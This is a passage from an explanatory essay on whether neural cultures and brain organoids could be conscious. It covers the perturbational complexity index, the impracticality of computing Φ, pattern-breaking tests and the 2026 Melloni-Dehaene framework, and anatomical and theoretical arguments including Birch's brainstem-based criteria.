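In *Cerebral organoids* (2018), the philosopher Andrea Lavazza and Massimini suggested adapting PCI for organoids. They thought existing organoids were unlikely to be conscious, and noted that none had shown the complex electrical activity of a conscious cortex. But they expected organoids to improve, and they noted that an organoid, like an unresponsive patient, can't communicate, so any test has to examine the tissue directly.

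Researchers could do the test without a magnetic coil by altering some of the neurons to fire when light shines on them. They could use another technique to make active neurons glow. This would allow finer control than a coil outside the skull and a more detailed recording than an EEG.

The harder problem is deciding what score would count as a sign of consciousness. Lavazza and Massimini proposed starting with adult humans who are awake, asleep, dreaming, under anaesthetic or brain-injured. Researchers would then move to less certain cases: newborn babies, other primates, rodents and finally organoids. They admitted that it would still be unclear how to validate the new index and where to put the cut-off. They thought the method could at best give a rough comparison on a common scale.

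The philosopher Joshua Shepherd questioned in a commentary whether such a test needs a theory of consciousness, given how little experts agree on what consciousness is. Lavazza and Massimini summarise his objection in their reply, *Cerebral organoids and consciousness*.

Shepherd has a point about patients. A doctor can reject integrated information theory and still trust PCI, because it classified correctly 150 people who could report what they had experienced. That justification doesn't carry over to organoids so easily, because PCI works in people by measuring something that differs between conscious and unconscious human brains. There is little reason to expect the same thing to matter in a piece of tissue half a millimetre wide unless one accepts a theory that says it should.

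In *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*, Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022) criticized the use of PCI more directly. Replying to Tsutomu Sawai and colleagues, who had also recommended PCI for organoids, they argued that in a flat culture or a single organoid it would measure only how well connected the neurons are. They wrote that connections are probably necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. They thought assembloids might be a more suitable target, since PCI was designed to measure interaction between different areas. Two of the four authors worked for Cortical Labs.

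They illustrated it with an ant nest. Disturbing a nest may make the ants' movements more complex, but that doesn't mean the nest as a whole is conscious. The example doesn't quite fit PCI, because ants scatter differently each time and the averaging would remove much of that movement.

A better example is a button wired to a large panel of lights, so that pressing it always sets off the same long, irregular sequence of flashes. Because the response is widespread, varied and repeatable, the panel would score close to 1, well above an awake person, yet hardly anyone would think it was conscious. A high score is much more informative in a patient, because a pulse to the cortex has to spread through the brain's own connections rather than trigger a prewired sequence. In a dish, researchers would need to know how the tissue produced the response before they could interpret the score.

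### Perturbing slices and cultures

Researchers had already tried a version of PCI on slices of animal cortex kept alive in fluid. A slice has much of the cortex's local wiring but no connection to a body, the senses or the rest of the brain. Without stimulation, its neurons tend to switch slowly between activity and silence, much as cortical neurons do in deep sleep.

*Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity during Synchronous and Desynchronized States* describes the slice version. An electrode in the deeper layers delivers a 0.1-millisecond pulse about once every ten seconds. Other electrodes record spiking, and the software marks a response as significant only if it lasts more than 50 milliseconds. The remaining steps are the same as in patients.

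Mattia D'Andola and colleagues found that the score rose when they added drugs that mimic the chemicals the brain releases when it is awake. Colombi and colleagues put this increase at about 80%, and the increase in people from dreamless sleep to waking at about 100%.

This is a problem for using PCI as a general test of consciousness. A slice of cortex in a dish shows most of the change in PCI that separates a sleeping person from a waking one, yet few people believe that the slice becomes conscious. It might do so in some minimal way, but it seems more likely that PCI measures a condition the cortex must meet for a person to be conscious, and that a slice can meet it without the other things a person needs.

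Computer models raise the same difficulty. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* calculated PCI for a simulated brain. When the simulated neurons quickly became less excitable after firing, the model produced slow waves and its PCI was low. When this effect was weaker, the model behaved more like a waking brain and its PCI was higher. Some people think a detailed enough brain simulation would be conscious, but even they probably wouldn't conclude from this model's PCI that it was.

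Colombi and colleagues, including Massimini, then ran the test on nine flat cultures of neurons from the cortex of rat embryos. Each culture was five to seven weeks old and growing on an array of about 60 electrodes. They pulsed two sites on each culture 120 times each, once every five seconds. Then they added carbachol, a drug that imitates acetylcholine, one of the chemicals that help keep the brain awake, and repeated the pulses an hour later.

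This was close to the awakening that Discover had imagined for organoids. The drug broke up the synchronised bursts and weakened the slow, sleep-like waves. A measure of the complexity of spontaneous activity rose by about 130%. But PCI rose by only 22%, and most of that came from a few cultures. Without one unusual culture, the increase was 11% and no longer statistically significant. A second version of PCI, based on slow voltage changes instead of spikes, rose only from 0.207 to 0.214.

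The team thinks the drug changed how individual neurons behaved, but that the cultures lacked the wiring to turn this into a complex response. When biologists separate cortical cells and let them reconnect on a flat surface, the cells form a nearly random network, without the layers and organised loops that a slice retains. The experiment used only nine cultures and one drug, so it can't establish which part of the architecture matters. But it shows that activity can look more awake while the underlying interactions change very little, so spontaneous activity alone could easily mislead researchers.

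In one of the nine cultures, PCI rose from 0.22 to 0.35. Doctors would take a score above 0.31 as a sign that a patient might be conscious, but that cut-off has no established meaning for a thin layer of rat neurons, so the culture's score shouldn't be interpreted the same way. Colombi and colleagues warn that scores from cultures, slices and people aren't comparable, partly because the recordings cover such different scales. A culture's score is calculated from spikes recorded at 60 points a fraction of a millimetre apart, while a patient's is calculated from estimated currents across the whole cortex.

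A low score wouldn't show that a culture feels nothing either. PCI missed three of the 50 minimally conscious patients, even with electrodes covering the whole scalp. A flat array touches only the underside of an organoid, so it could miss a complex response deeper inside. And recurrent processing theory requires only local loops, so if it is right, tissue could have experiences even if a pulse never spreads far.

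PCI could still be useful for tracking changes in a single culture. If researchers pulsed the culture every week through the same electrodes, a sudden rise in its score would suggest that its wiring had become more like that of a waking cortex. That would justify a closer look, though it wouldn't show that the culture was conscious.

### Why nobody can compute Φ for a culture

In principle, Φ seems to offer a more direct answer, because according to integrated information theory it measures how conscious a culture is. But calculating Φ for a culture is impossible in practice, and slow computers are only part of the reason.

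Φ depends on what a system would do in every state it could be in, including states it never enters. Suppose two devices each have two switches. In the first device, each switch copies the other's last position, while in the second, each switch copies its own. If both switches start on, they stay on in either device, so recordings of the two devices would be identical.

But the devices have different values of Φ. Cutting the first device in half removes the only influence on each switch, so its Φ is 2 bits on an early version of the theory. The second device's switches never affect each other, so cutting it in half changes nothing and its Φ is zero. Someone could tell the devices apart by turning one switch off. The other switch would go off at the next step in the first device but stay on in the second.

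To calculate Φ for a real system, researchers would have to put it into every possible state and see what happened next. Two switches have only four states. An array of 60 electrodes, each counted as either active or silent, has 2⁶⁰ states, or about a billion billion. Testing one every millisecond would take around 37 million years, and each would need many repeats because neurons are unreliable. For the 800,000 neurons on a CL1, the number of states has about 241,000 digits.

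Electrodes couldn't carry out this experiment even with unlimited time. They can make nearby neurons fire, but they can't hold hundreds of thousands of others in a chosen pattern. They also can't detect most of the neurons, and an unrecorded neuron that drives two recorded ones can make those two appear to influence each other.

Another problem is that the full calculation is feasible in practice only for systems of about a dozen elements. Researchers would need to find the division that does the least damage, and 60 elements can be divided into two groups in more than 500 million billion ways. They would also have to repeat the search for every smaller set of elements, because under the theory the set with the highest Φ is the conscious one. It's also unclear whether an element should be a neuron, part of a neuron or a group of neurons, and under the theory researchers would have to try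 the alternatives to see which gives the highest value.

Researchers therefore use substitutes they can calculate. One is neural complexity, the measure of spontaneous activity that rose by 130% in the rat cultures. To calculate it, Colombi and colleagues divided the electrodes at random into two groups and worked out how much they could infer about one group's firing rate from the other's. They did this 100 times for each of several group sizes, averaged the results for each size and added up the averages. The measure captures shared activity between parts of a culture, but it can't distinguish parts that influence each other from parts that are both responding to something else.

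Other substitutes measure how well the whole system's past predicts its future, compared with predictions made from each part separately. They take timing into account, but they still use only the states the culture was in during the recording. In 2019, Pedro Mediano, Anil Seth and Adam Barrett compared six such measures on small simulated networks whose wiring was fully known, and no two agreed in every test. There is therefore little reason to trust any one of them as an estimate of Φ in a culture whose wiring is mostly unknown.

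PCI measures the response to a pulse, so it can detect whether parts actually influence each other. But it tests the effects of pulses at a few sites, not the effects of every possible state, and it can disagree completely with integrated information theory, which inspired it. In the panel of lights, signals travel from the button to the bulbs and never back. The theory gives any system without feedback a Φ of zero, however complex its response, so the panel would have nearly the highest possible PCI but, according to the theory, no consciousness.

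## Can a neural culture be tested by breaking a pattern it has learned?

To test whether neural tissue keeps a record of earlier stimulation, researchers repeat a pattern many times, break it, and check whether the response changes. A complex response to a pulse isn't evidence of such a record, because tissue without one can also respond that way. In November 2026 the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a series of these pattern-breaking tests for organoids, based on a test that Dehaene helped to develop for patients who can't communicate.

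### A change in a sound and a break in a rule

Suppose you hear "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu" over and over. The "bu" is a local change because it differs from the sound before it, but after a few repetitions you expect it. If you then hear "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba", nothing changes within the sequence, but it is a global violation because it breaks the rule that the earlier sequences followed. To respond to it, your brain must retain a pattern over several seconds rather than compare each sound with the last.

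Tristan Bekinschtein, Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues introduced this local-global test in 2009, using tones of two pitches instead of syllables. Each sequence of five tones took about two-thirds of a second, and the next began about a second and a half later. The team played the usual sequence 20 to 30 times before breaking the rule. After that, about one sequence in five broke it.

In some blocks the usual sequence ended with a different tone, and in others all five tones were the same. With syllables in place of tones, there are four cases:

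| Usual sequence in the block | Sequence played | Local change | Global violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ba-ba-ba-ba-bu | ba-ba-ba-ba-bu | yes | no |
| ba-ba-ba-ba-bu | ba-ba-ba-ba-ba | no | yes |
| ba-ba-ba-ba-ba | ba-ba-ba-ba-ba | no | no |
| ba-ba-ba-ba-ba | ba-ba-ba-ba-bu | yes | yes |

The researchers measure the global effect by comparing the two rare sequences with the two usual ones. Each pair contains one sequence ending in "bu" and one ending in "ba", so a stronger reaction to "bu" can't produce the effect by itself.

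In healthy volunteers, a local change produced an early response in the auditory cortex, even when they were busy with a visual task. A global violation produced a later response that spread across much of the brain, but only in volunteers who were paying attention and knew the rule had been broken. The team proposed this later response as a sign of conscious processing.

### Results in unresponsive patients

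In the original study, the global effect was absent in all four vegetative patients and present in three of the four minimally conscious patients. Two years later, Frédéric Faugeras and colleagues tested 22 vegetative patients and found the effect in two. Both showed clear behavioural signs of consciousness within four days. This suggests that the test can detect consciousness before a doctor can, although the evidence comes from only two patients.

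In 2013 Jean-Rémi King and colleagues analysed recordings from 104 patients, using software trained to recognise each patient's own response. About 60% of recordings showed the local effect, whatever the patient's state. The global effect appeared in 14% of recordings from vegetative patients, 31% from minimally conscious patients and 52% from conscious patients. It was more common in patients with higher levels of consciousness, as expected, but the test missed about half the patients who were known to be conscious. PCI missed far fewer minimally conscious patients than this test did.

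Melanie Strauss and colleagues found in 2015 that the global response also vanished in every stage of sleep they studied, while the local response survived in a reduced form. One of those stages was REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, so someone having a nightmare would probably fail the test.

Results from coma patients pose a harder problem for the test. In 2015 Athina Tzovara, Marzia De Lucia and colleagues played usual and rare sequences to 24 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. In ten of them, software distinguished the brain's responses to the two kinds of sequence more often than expected by chance. Five of those ten were sedated and cooled at the time and could not be roused. The team concluded that a brain can detect global violations while deeply unconscious.

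Naccache, Dehaene, Bekinschtein and others replied that the software might have picked up simpler statistical regularities. For example, when the usual sequence is five identical tones, the other tone is rare throughout the block. A brain that reacts more strongly to rare tones would respond differently to the violation without having learned anything about sequences. The two kinds of block are meant to remove this problem, but they do so only if the analysis balances them properly. Otherwise, software trained to find any difference can use the one caused by the rare tone.

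Neither side could ask the patients what they had experienced, so the coma results don't prove that the global effect can occur without consciousness. But they make it unsafe to treat the effect as proof of consciousness, even in a human brain.

A study of fetuses shows how much the interpretation of this test depends on prior beliefs. Julia Moser and colleagues (2021) played a version of it to 56 fetuses in the last third of pregnancy and found a reliable response to global violations only after 35 weeks. They took this as support for the idea that fetuses can consciously process sounds late in pregnancy. Someone who is confident that fetuses aren't conscious could take the same result as evidence that the response doesn't require consciousness.

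### The Melloni-Dehaene framework

Melloni and Dehaene published their proposal on 11 November 2026 in a special issue of the journal *Neuron* on brain organoids. Melloni does not believe today's organoids are conscious, according to an announcement from Ruhr University Bochum (Weiler, 2026, *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*). But she thinks the technology is developing so fast that a conscious organoid is conceivable, and that researchers should work out now how to test for one.

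5-tv.ru's *Neuron*, a Russian news report that takes its title from the journal, describes the method in more detail. The framework contains eight tests of differing difficulty, each requiring a certain level of information processing. Researchers would stimulate an organoid with a repeating sequence of electrical pulses instead of sounds, then change the order and measure whether the tissue's activity changed. They would look especially for a response when an expected pulse did not arrive. Neither account lists the eight tests.

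5-tv.ru reports only that characteristic responses in several of the tests could justify further study of what the organoid can do. Melloni also distinguishes responding to a stimulus from experiencing it, because cells can transmit electrical signals without being conscious.

A graded series of tests could show more than a single test with a cut-off. If an organoid responded to a change of pulse but never to a broken rule, researchers would learn what kind of processing it lacked. They could then repeat the harder tests as they made organoids larger or joined more of them together. Using electrical pulses also avoids a problem with testing patients, some of whom fail the test because they are deaf or fall asleep. No organoid results from this proposal have been published yet, but earlier experiments on other neural tissue give some idea of what the easier tests would find.

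### Telling deviance detection from adaptation

Suppose electrode A delivers nine of every ten pulses and electrode B delivers the tenth. The culture may respond more strongly to B because the neurons and connections that A activates have become less responsive through repeated use, while those that B activates have been used less. This effect, which neuroscientists call stimulus-specific adaptation, is a simpler explanation than surprise.

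Deviance detection means that the response depends on the rare stimulus breaking an established pattern. Swapping the two electrodes helps check whether one site simply produces stronger responses than the other. But it doesn't rule out adaptation, because the site stimulated less often always has more time to recover between stimuli.

A better control is to pulse ten different electrodes equally often in a random order. B still delivers one pulse in ten, so it gets as much rest as before, but there is no regular pattern to break. If the response to B is stronger when A delivers all the other pulses than when they are spread over nine electrodes, adaptation at B's site can't explain the difference.

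Even this control is imperfect in a dish, because electrodes sit close together and a pulse from one often activates neurons that another can reach. Some of the nine other electrodes may therefore tire the neurons that B activates. This would weaken the response to B in the control and make deviance detection seem present when it wasn't. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing electrodes that activate as few of the same neurons as possible.

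In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2003, Danny Eytan, Naama Brenner and Shimon Marom sent pulses to two sites in flat cultures of cortical neurons, one often and the other rarely. The response to the frequent pulses weakened, as adaptation predicts. The response to the rare pulses grew stronger, but only if the frequent pulses were also present, so rest alone could not explain the increase. The team traced it to inhibitory connections between neurons, so a fairly simple change in the balance of the network may have been responsible.

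In 2025 Hirokazu Takahashi's laboratory at the University of Tokyo reported a more demanding test on flat cultures of rat cortical neurons. The cultures showed deviance detection beyond what adaptation would produce, and their responses also depended on how regular the sequence of pulses was. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which help connections between neurons change strength, reduced the effect.

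If flat cultures can detect a break in a pattern despite their nearly random wiring, an organoid's response to an odd pulse would be weak evidence that it was conscious. Researchers already treat the equivalent response in people as unconscious because it continues during sleep and distraction.

The recent organoid experiments don't settle whether organoids can do more, because neither the team whose connected organoids Starr described nor the team that used Braille letters broke an established pattern.

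### Responding to a pulse that never comes

A response to a missing pulse is harder to explain by adaptation, because there is no new stimulus to respond to. The tissue must produce the response itself at about the time the pulse was due, which looks much more like expectation.

Even an isolated retina can respond when a pattern breaks. In 2007 Greg Schwartz, Michael Berry and colleagues removed retinas from salamanders and mice and showed them regular flashes of light. When the flashes stopped, some of the cells that normally send signals to the brain fired at roughly the moment when the next flash should have come. If the flashes had been further apart, the cells fired later. Hardly anyone thinks an isolated retina sees anything, so passing this test is poor evidence of consciousness, at least when the pattern is a simple, rapid rhythm.

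Slices of cortex can learn more specific timings. Benjamin Liu and Dean Buonomano (2025) altered neurons in slices so that light activated them, then trained the slices on pairs of stimuli separated by particular intervals. After 24 hours, the activity in a slice reflected its trained interval, as if it predicted when the second stimulus was due. Some neurons responded when the timing was wrong. The slices also replayed the learned pattern without stimulation.

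The slices' behaviour shows that local circuits in the cortex can learn to predict the timing of a stimulus without input from other brain regions. Under some theories, such a circuit could have experiences, but the experiment gives no independent reason to think that the slices did.

A global violation is a harder test than either of these. The retina's response depends on a rhythm measured in fractions of a second, and the slices had a day to learn one interval. In the local-global test, a person learns an arbitrary rule about groups of sounds in about a minute, and can learn the opposite rule in the next block. An organoid that did the same with pulses would have an ability that neither experiment demonstrated.

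### What a pass would mean

The case for treating the global effect as a sign of consciousness depends heavily on global workspace theory, which predicts a late, widespread response when someone consciously notices a broken rule. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the 2017 account of consciousness by Dehaene and others as "purely computational". If consciousness consists of certain computations, a culture that performed them would be conscious, whatever it was made of. Someone who thinks consciousness also needs a brainstem, a body or a particular physical structure has no reason to draw that conclusion.

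It's also unclear what a widespread response would look like in an organoid half a millimetre wide. In a human brain, the late response connects distant regions that do different jobs. In a culture, a single pulse often sets off a burst in which most of the neurons fire together for a fraction of a second. The burst reaches the whole network, but the network may not have separate memory, planning or speech systems. Researchers would have to show that the response carried information about the broken rule to parts of the tissue that used it in different ways, not just that the total number of spikes rose.

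Even in people, the late response may have more to do with acting on an experience than with having it. In 2020 Michael Cohen, Michael Pitts and colleagues compared brain responses to images people saw and images they didn't see. When volunteers had to report what they saw, their brains showed a large late wave of the kind that global violations produce. The wave was absent when they had no task, although they still saw the images.

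The theory has also had mixed results in direct tests. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* (2025), to which both Dehaene and Melloni contributed, tested it against integrated information theory in 256 people. Workspace theory predicted a second burst of activity when an image disappeared, and the researchers mostly failed to find it. Other results fitted workspace theory better, and some of integrated information theory's predictions also failed, so the study didn't refute workspace theory. But it does give us less reason to trust a test that depends on workspace theory.

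Hakwan Lau and colleagues make a broader objection in another *Neuron* article. According to The Brighter Side's *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?*, they argue that many experiments change how well the brain processes a stimulus at the same time as they change whether a person is conscious of it. This objection seems to apply to the local-global test. A volunteer busy with a visual task is unaware of the rule but also has less attention available for working it out, so either could explain the missing response. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* likewise argues that consciousness and cognition need different kinds of explanation, even though they usually occur together in people. If a culture passed the test, that would be direct evidence of cognition, but inferring experience from it would require a further argument.

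If cultures passed at rates similar to those of King's patients, a single result shouldn't change anyone's view very much. Suppose, as in the Pong example, that someone starts by thinking there is a 1% chance that a culture is conscious. Suppose also that conscious cultures pass 52% of the time and unconscious ones 14% of the time, matching King's figures for conscious and vegetative patients. A pass would raise their estimate to about 3.6%, and a failure would lower it to about 0.6%. The true rates for cultures could be very different, because King's figures come from human brains and some of the vegetative patients who passed may have been conscious.

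### What a failure would mean

Failing the test would be weak evidence that a culture isn't conscious. Conscious patients fail about half the time, dreamers fail, and so do healthy people who are concentrating on something else. On theories that locate basic feelings in the brainstem, a creature could be in pain without being able to learn any rule about sequences, so the test could miss the kind of experience that matters most morally.

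Researchers may also choose the wrong pulses. A person's ear and auditory pathway evolved to deliver sounds to the cortex in a form it can use, but nobody knows in advance which electrodes, voltages and rhythms a particular culture can distinguish. When Cortical Labs and Honda trained cultures to follow a smell, only 12 of about 1,300 combinations of settings gave steady signs of learning over several attempts, according to Hi-News.ru's *Выращенный в лаборатории мозг читает Брайль и управляет роботом-собакой*. A team that tried only one combination would probably have concluded that the cultures couldn't learn the task.

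Researchers could guard against this by checking that the culture responds reliably to each pulse and differently to the two kinds before testing any rule. If a culture met both conditions and still didn't respond to global violations, the result would show that the signals arrived but the tissue didn't use them to detect those violations.

Trying many settings creates the opposite risk. If a team tests a hundred combinations on a culture that detects nothing, about five will appear to succeed at the usual 5% threshold. The team would need to repeat any apparent success on fresh recordings with the same settings.

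### Whether testing creates the ability

In the local-global test, researchers have to teach a culture a rule before they can break it, and stimulation changes neural cultures. A block of 100 sequences of five pulses would deliver about 500 pulses in under four minutes, while the Tokyo team changed the responses of its connected organoids with only 200 pulses a day. If a culture passes after several weeks of testing, the tests themselves may have given it the ability to pass.

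Martina Lamberti, Joost le Feber and colleagues (2023) found that activity in flat cultures carried information about upcoming pulses. At first, this information depended strongly on traces of the most recent pulses. Over 20 hours of stimulation at particular sites, the connections changed and the cultures depended less on those short-lived traces. A researcher who tested a culture after those 20 hours would have been studying a network with different connections from the one at the start.

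Rest between sessions may not solve the problem. The organoids that learned to balance a pole lost their improvement within 45 minutes, but Geekweek's *Mózg na czipie zastąpi dzisiejsze komputery?* reports that cultures can retain learned behaviour for up to 48 hours with help from molecules such as BDNF, a protein that supports neurons. If so, a test could partly measure what the culture learned the day before.

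A pass would still be meaningful. People's ability to read is no less real because somebody taught them. If detecting global violations indicated consciousness, a culture that had acquired the ability through testing would matter as much as one that had it from the start. The researchers might then have helped to create the consciousness they were trying to detect. But we could infer little from a pass about untested cultures of the same type.

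The result also depends on what the culture has learned. A network trained for weeks on one sequence may have formed connections specific to those electrodes and that rhythm, so that any departure from the sequence produces an unusual response even if the network has no general ability to find rules. To test for that ability, researchers could switch to a new sequence on electrodes they had never used and see whether the culture learned it within minutes.

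Researchers could measure the effect of testing itself by dividing cultures from one batch into three groups. They would test the first group every week, give the second the same number of pulses in random order, and leave the third unstimulated. At the end, they would test all three once with an unfamiliar sequence. If only the first group passed, repeated testing had probably created the ability. If only the first two passed, stimulation of any kind might be enough to create it.

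Biological computers complicate this further because ordinary use also trains them. DishBrain's feedback, for example, gave its cultures a lot of practice with ordered and disordered input before anyone could have tested them. An owner who tested a fresh culture therefore couldn't tell from the result how the same culture would respond after months of use.

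## Do anatomy and theories of consciousness rule the possibility in or out?

A biologist could also examine how a culture is built. If consciousness requires certain parts, a culture that lacks them is not conscious, however it responds to a broken pattern, and the biologist could check for them without training the tissue. But researchers agree much more about which parts cultures lack than about which parts consciousness requires.

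### The case against

Kosik (2024), in *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, and Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, make most of the arguments. Kosik is a neuroscientist, and Croxford and Bayne are philosophers. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, adds a point about arousal, which here means being awake rather than in a coma. Together their case has four premises:

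1. Organoids lack brain regions, and connections between regions, that consciousness needs.
2. Their cells are too immature to form the circuits that consciousness needs.
3. They have never had a body or senses, and consciousness needs these too.
4. They have no arousal system, and no human brain is conscious without one.

Any one of these premises would be enough to rule out consciousness, even if another were weak. But each combines a fact about organoids with a claim about what consciousness requires. Although the facts are mostly right for now, the claims are harder to support.

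To support the first premise, Kosik points to the upper layers of the cortex, whose intricate circuits do much of the cortex's computing. These layers grew much larger during human evolution because a zone of dividing cells in the fetal brain expanded. Organoids don't reproduce that expansion.

A missing brain part counts against consciousness only if consciousness depends on it. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Hank Greely's point that organoids have no two-sided cortex with distinct lobes, no cerebellum and no hippocampus. The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet Birch notes that someone born without one can develop normally apart from trouble controlling movement. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can't form lasting memories of events, but they are still conscious.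 Of the three, only the missing cortical organisation gives much reason to doubt that organoids could be conscious.

The second premise may fail before the others. Kosik describes organoid cells as stunted and notes that organoids usually lack blood vessels and microglia (the brain's immune cells) because these come from a different part of the embryo. But Wood and colleagues cite separate experiments that produced organoids with microglia, with vessel-like networks and with distinct cortical layers.

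The two papers also disagree about whether an organoid can be matched to a stage of brain development. Wood and colleagues say that organoids can match a fetal brain at 24 weeks, judging by which genes are active. They point out that the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, connects to the cortex between 24 and 28 weeks, and that some researchers think conscious pain depends on this connection. Kosik thinks it is a mistake to assign a small piece of tissue to any stage of brain development. His argument is stronger, at least for organoids made only of cortex, because they have no thalamus and so can't form this connection even if their cells are the right age.

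### Does consciousness need a body?

A fetus's brain gets blood from a beating heart, signals from the gut, and feedback when the limbs move. An organoid develops without any of these. Kosik argues that if a culture only mirrors its input, saying it has experiences is like saying a camera has vision. He accepts that organoids produce organised activity before any input arrives, as though ready to encode experience, but he thinks they are in a "representational limbo", with nothing to be aware of.

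Croxford and Bayne give two arguments for a similar conclusion. One is that consciousness depends on the body and its surroundings. They note that this rules out consciousness in organoids only if a mind has to extend beyond the brain. It isn't enough that a mind can do so, as some philosophers believe.

They also argue that consciousness depends on representation, meaning brain states that are about something. Activity in your visual cortex is about a cup partly because cups cause it and partly because you use it to reach for them. If an organoid has no senses or muscles, it's hard to see what could make any pattern of its spikes be about anything.

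Both arguments concern organoids with no input or output. Croxford and Bayne set aside those joined to sensory tissue, robots or computers, which they think raise different questions. But a biological computer is joined to electronics by definition. When the cultures of Zhou and colleagues steered a simulated creature towards food, the smell determined the pulses a culture received, and its spikes helped determine the next smell. The culture therefore had a source of information and a way of acting on it, though people can reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to a body. So one of the best arguments against consciousness in a stored organoid is weaker for an organoid used as a computer. Kosik himself says that closed loops and robotic attachments, along with more brain-like circuits, might make the possibility of consciousness more serious.

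### A warning against dogma

Wood and colleagues accept that today's organoids are far from human brains, but they object to how confidently other researchers dismiss the possibility of consciousness in the near future. For example, the International Society for Stem Cell Research exempts organoids from some ethical oversight because it sees no biological evidence of consciousness or pain perception that would call for stricter review.

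Wood and colleagues argue mainly from development. A heart organoid starts beating once it is mature enough. Brain organoids follow the genetic programme that produces a conscious brain in a fetus, and they already form some of the networks that neuroscientists associate with consciousness. Wood and colleagues therefore ask why consciousness should stay absent while other brain functions appear, and they put the burden of proof on the sceptics. They also think the sceptics face a dilemma, because organoids are useful to the extent that they develop as a brain does.

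The comparison with the heart is weaker than it looks, because heart cells can beat on their own in a dish, whereas the cortex needs signals from the thalamus and the senses to develop normally. A model can also be accurate in some respects and not others. An organoid can show how the Zika virus stunts a growing brain without doing most of what a brain does. Moving the burden of proof doesn't produce any evidence, and people need evidence whether they predict that organoids will become conscious or that they won't.

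Wood and colleagues have a stronger argument about timing. Evidence that an organoid isn't conscious today is little help in predicting what laboratories will grow in ten years. Kosik's title ends with "yet", but he also rules out organoid consciousness with "technologies of the near future", which is partly a forecast about engineering.

Their argument covers only assembloids and those organoids that develop several regions without guidance, because a single region may lack the integrated structure that some theories require. It does not cover the flat cortical cultures on a CL1 or FinalSpark's forebrain organoids.

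### What each theory would require of a culture

*Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examines three theories in detail. One is the temporal circuit hypothesis, which ties consciousness to a balance between attention to oneself and attention to the world. For example, someone washing up may be thinking about a holiday until a glass slips from her hand and draws her attention back to the world. Brain scans link the two kinds of attention to different networks, and in conscious people activity keeps moving between these networks through a series of intermediate states. In people who are anaesthetised or unconscious after a brain injury, activity reaches either network less often. A region called the anterior insula seems to control the switching.

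Under this hypothesis, a conscious culture would need something that did the job of each network and something that switched between them. It would also need a self to be aware of its surroundings. Owen and colleagues think the self is the hardest part to check. Researchers who scan people can assume that each person has a self, but they can't assume that an organoid does.

Under global workspace theory, a conscious culture would need specialised systems and a workspace that sent information to all of them. Neuroscientists identify specialised systems in people by what they do. They know that Broca's area is involved in speech, for instance, because it is active when people speak. An organoid doesn't speak, see or hear, so researchers would have to guess from its anatomy whether it has such systems. Its small size might not rule out a workspace, because on some readings of the theory, Owen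 and colleagues note, a network of just a few units could have one.

Integrated information theory is the most permissive of the three. Under this theory, a culture with feedback between its neurons could have some consciousness, and it would feel pain if its causal structure matched the one that corresponds to pain in a human brain. The theory doesn't require neurons, so a kidney organoid with enough integrated information (Φ) would also be conscious. Owen and colleagues say supporters may have to accept this unless someone can show that only neurons have the right structure.

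*Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) adds higher-order theories and the enactive theory. Under higher-order theories, a system is conscious if it represents its own representations, while under the enactive theory it must have a body that interacts skilfully with its surroundings. The table compares these with the other theories that come up most often. The last column is a rough judgement about flat cultures and single-region organoids in 2026.

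| Theory | What a culture would need | Would today's cultures qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order | representations of its own representations | almost certainly not |
| Temporal circuit | a self-directed system, a world-directed system and a switch | almost certainly not |
| Global workspace | specialised systems and a workspace connecting them | very probably not |
| Enactive | a body that acts skilfully on its surroundings | no in storage, doubtful in a closed loop |
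| Brainstem-based | a working midbrain (the top of the brainstem) | no |
| Recurrent processing | local loops that carry sensory information | possibly |
| Integrated information | feedback that gives it more Φ than its parts or any larger system it belongs to | probably, to a small degree |

The answer depends largely on whether a theory is global or local. Global theories, such as workspace theory, tie consciousness to coordination across a brain. Under these theories, a single-region organoid is unlikely to be conscious, and concern would begin when researchers fuse several regions with different functions. Local theories, such as recurrent processing theory, tie consciousness to what happens within a small circuit. If a local theory is right, fusing organoids may matter much less, and even a flat culture could be conscious once it forms the right loops. A large culture might then contain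 many tiny, separate experiences.

However, the evidence for local theories comes from people who were awake and had whole brains. Victor Lamme's experiments compare images that volunteers see with images that they miss. They may show what makes an already conscious brain see an image, but they can't show that a loop by itself is enough for consciousness.

So anatomy makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that today's cultures are conscious. Most of the theories in the table imply that they aren't, including some that agree on little else. Kosik thinks integrated information theory is the only possible exception, and a dubious one.

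Niikawa and colleagues respond to the same disagreement more cautiously. They argue that when theories disagree about whether something is conscious, and treating it as unconscious could harm it, people should assume it is conscious and ask what kind of experiences it might have. Croxford and Bayne reply that this standard is too loose, since some accounts allow that even plants might be conscious. They would take precautions only where there is "reasonable suspicion", based on assumptions that most experts share. Croxford and Bayne's standard is better for deciding which precautions to require, but experts might share an assumption only because they have never studied anything like a neural culture.

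### Birch's brainstem rule

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, looks for a rule that people who hold different theories of consciousness could accept. He calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions.

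He thinks five views about the basis of sentience deserve to be taken seriously. From the most demanding to the least, they are that sentience needs:

- brain mechanisms found only in primates
- the neocortex, the layered cortex found in mammals
- the neocortex or something that does the same job, as part of a bird's brain may
- the midbrain, in an animal with a backbone
- the midbrain or something that does the same job, as part of an insect's brain may.

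Birch excludes the idea that sentience requires language, since people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can later describe what they experienced. He also excludes the idea that a spinal cord on its own could be sentient, and the full version of integrated information theory, which he considers too speculative to guide policy.

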